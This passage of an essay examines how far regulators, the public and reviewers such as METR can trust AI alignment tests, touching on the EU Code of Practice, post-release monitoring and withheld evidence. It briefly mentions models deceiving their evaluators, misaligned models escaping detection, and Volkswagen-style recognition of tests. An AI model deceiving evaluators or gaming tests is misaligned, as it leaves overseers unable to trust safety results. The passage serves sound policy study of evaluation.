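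Gasser and colleagues go further and claim that every metric inevitably decays under enough of this pressure, which seems too strong. A developer can't easily optimise for a test it has never seen, and optimising for a measure is no problem if the measure is very close to what people care about, such as whether maintainers accept a model's code. The Volkswagen case also gives some reason for hope, because researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the company by driving its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They didn't work for Volkswagen, and measuring the cars in use meant they didn't need a laboratory test that the software couldn't recognise. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives and letting benchmarks lapse unless somebody revalidates them.

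### Regulators

A regulator usually relies on tests the developer ran. It has less technical knowledge than the developer, but it can demand evidence, which a private researcher can't. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a mild use of this power. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories must evaluate these models with scientific rigour, which includes internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound for the test as the company ran it. External validity means the result can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can obtain the same result. The company must also use methods that reduce the risk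 of a model deceiving its evaluators and, in most cases, involve independent outside evaluators.

External validity is close to the validity assumption, so a signatory has to justify relying on the test. But the code often calls for "state of the art" methods, and if the best available assessment catches only 20 per cent of misaligned models, a company could use it conscientiously and still leave the regulator with a 4 per cent risk. The code partly allows for this by calling for a safety margin to cover weaknesses in companies' assessments. In the example where release is justified below 1 per cent, a company that knew only that its detection rate was between 20 and 90 per cent would have to assume the 4 per cent risk and hold the model back.

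Someone has to monitor AI systems after release to find out whether the tests predicted how they would behave. Gasser and colleagues note that the AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems on the market and report serious incidents. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that this kind of monitoring was much less developed than testing before release.

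### The public

Most people can't check an alignment test, but that doesn't help them meet Wright's regress condition. The condition concerns whether more secure checks exist, and the developer could run them. Similarly, a passenger isn't entitled to assume that an aeroplane is airworthy just because they can't inspect it. If they have a right to board without worrying, it comes from their reasons to think that competent people have inspected it.

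The public therefore depends on what developers and outside reviewers report. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic explaining that when it calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model did better on tests somebody built. The company adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". This is frank, but readers still need somebody to tell them how sound the tests are.

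METR is well placed to do so, though not perfectly independent. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it access to their models and free computing credits, and they could withdraw both. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's internal report but little else. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

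METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could speed up the race that makes testing hard. But the public still has to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

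Withheld evidence can be less reassuring than what companies publish. The October reviewers saw examples missing from the public version of the risk report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. METR's best guess is that the July models posed a low risk because they weren't capable enough to pose a higher one. A reader who trusts METR can accept that guess, but METR's authority doesn't justify the same trust in the alignment tests, because METR itself doesn't trust them that much.
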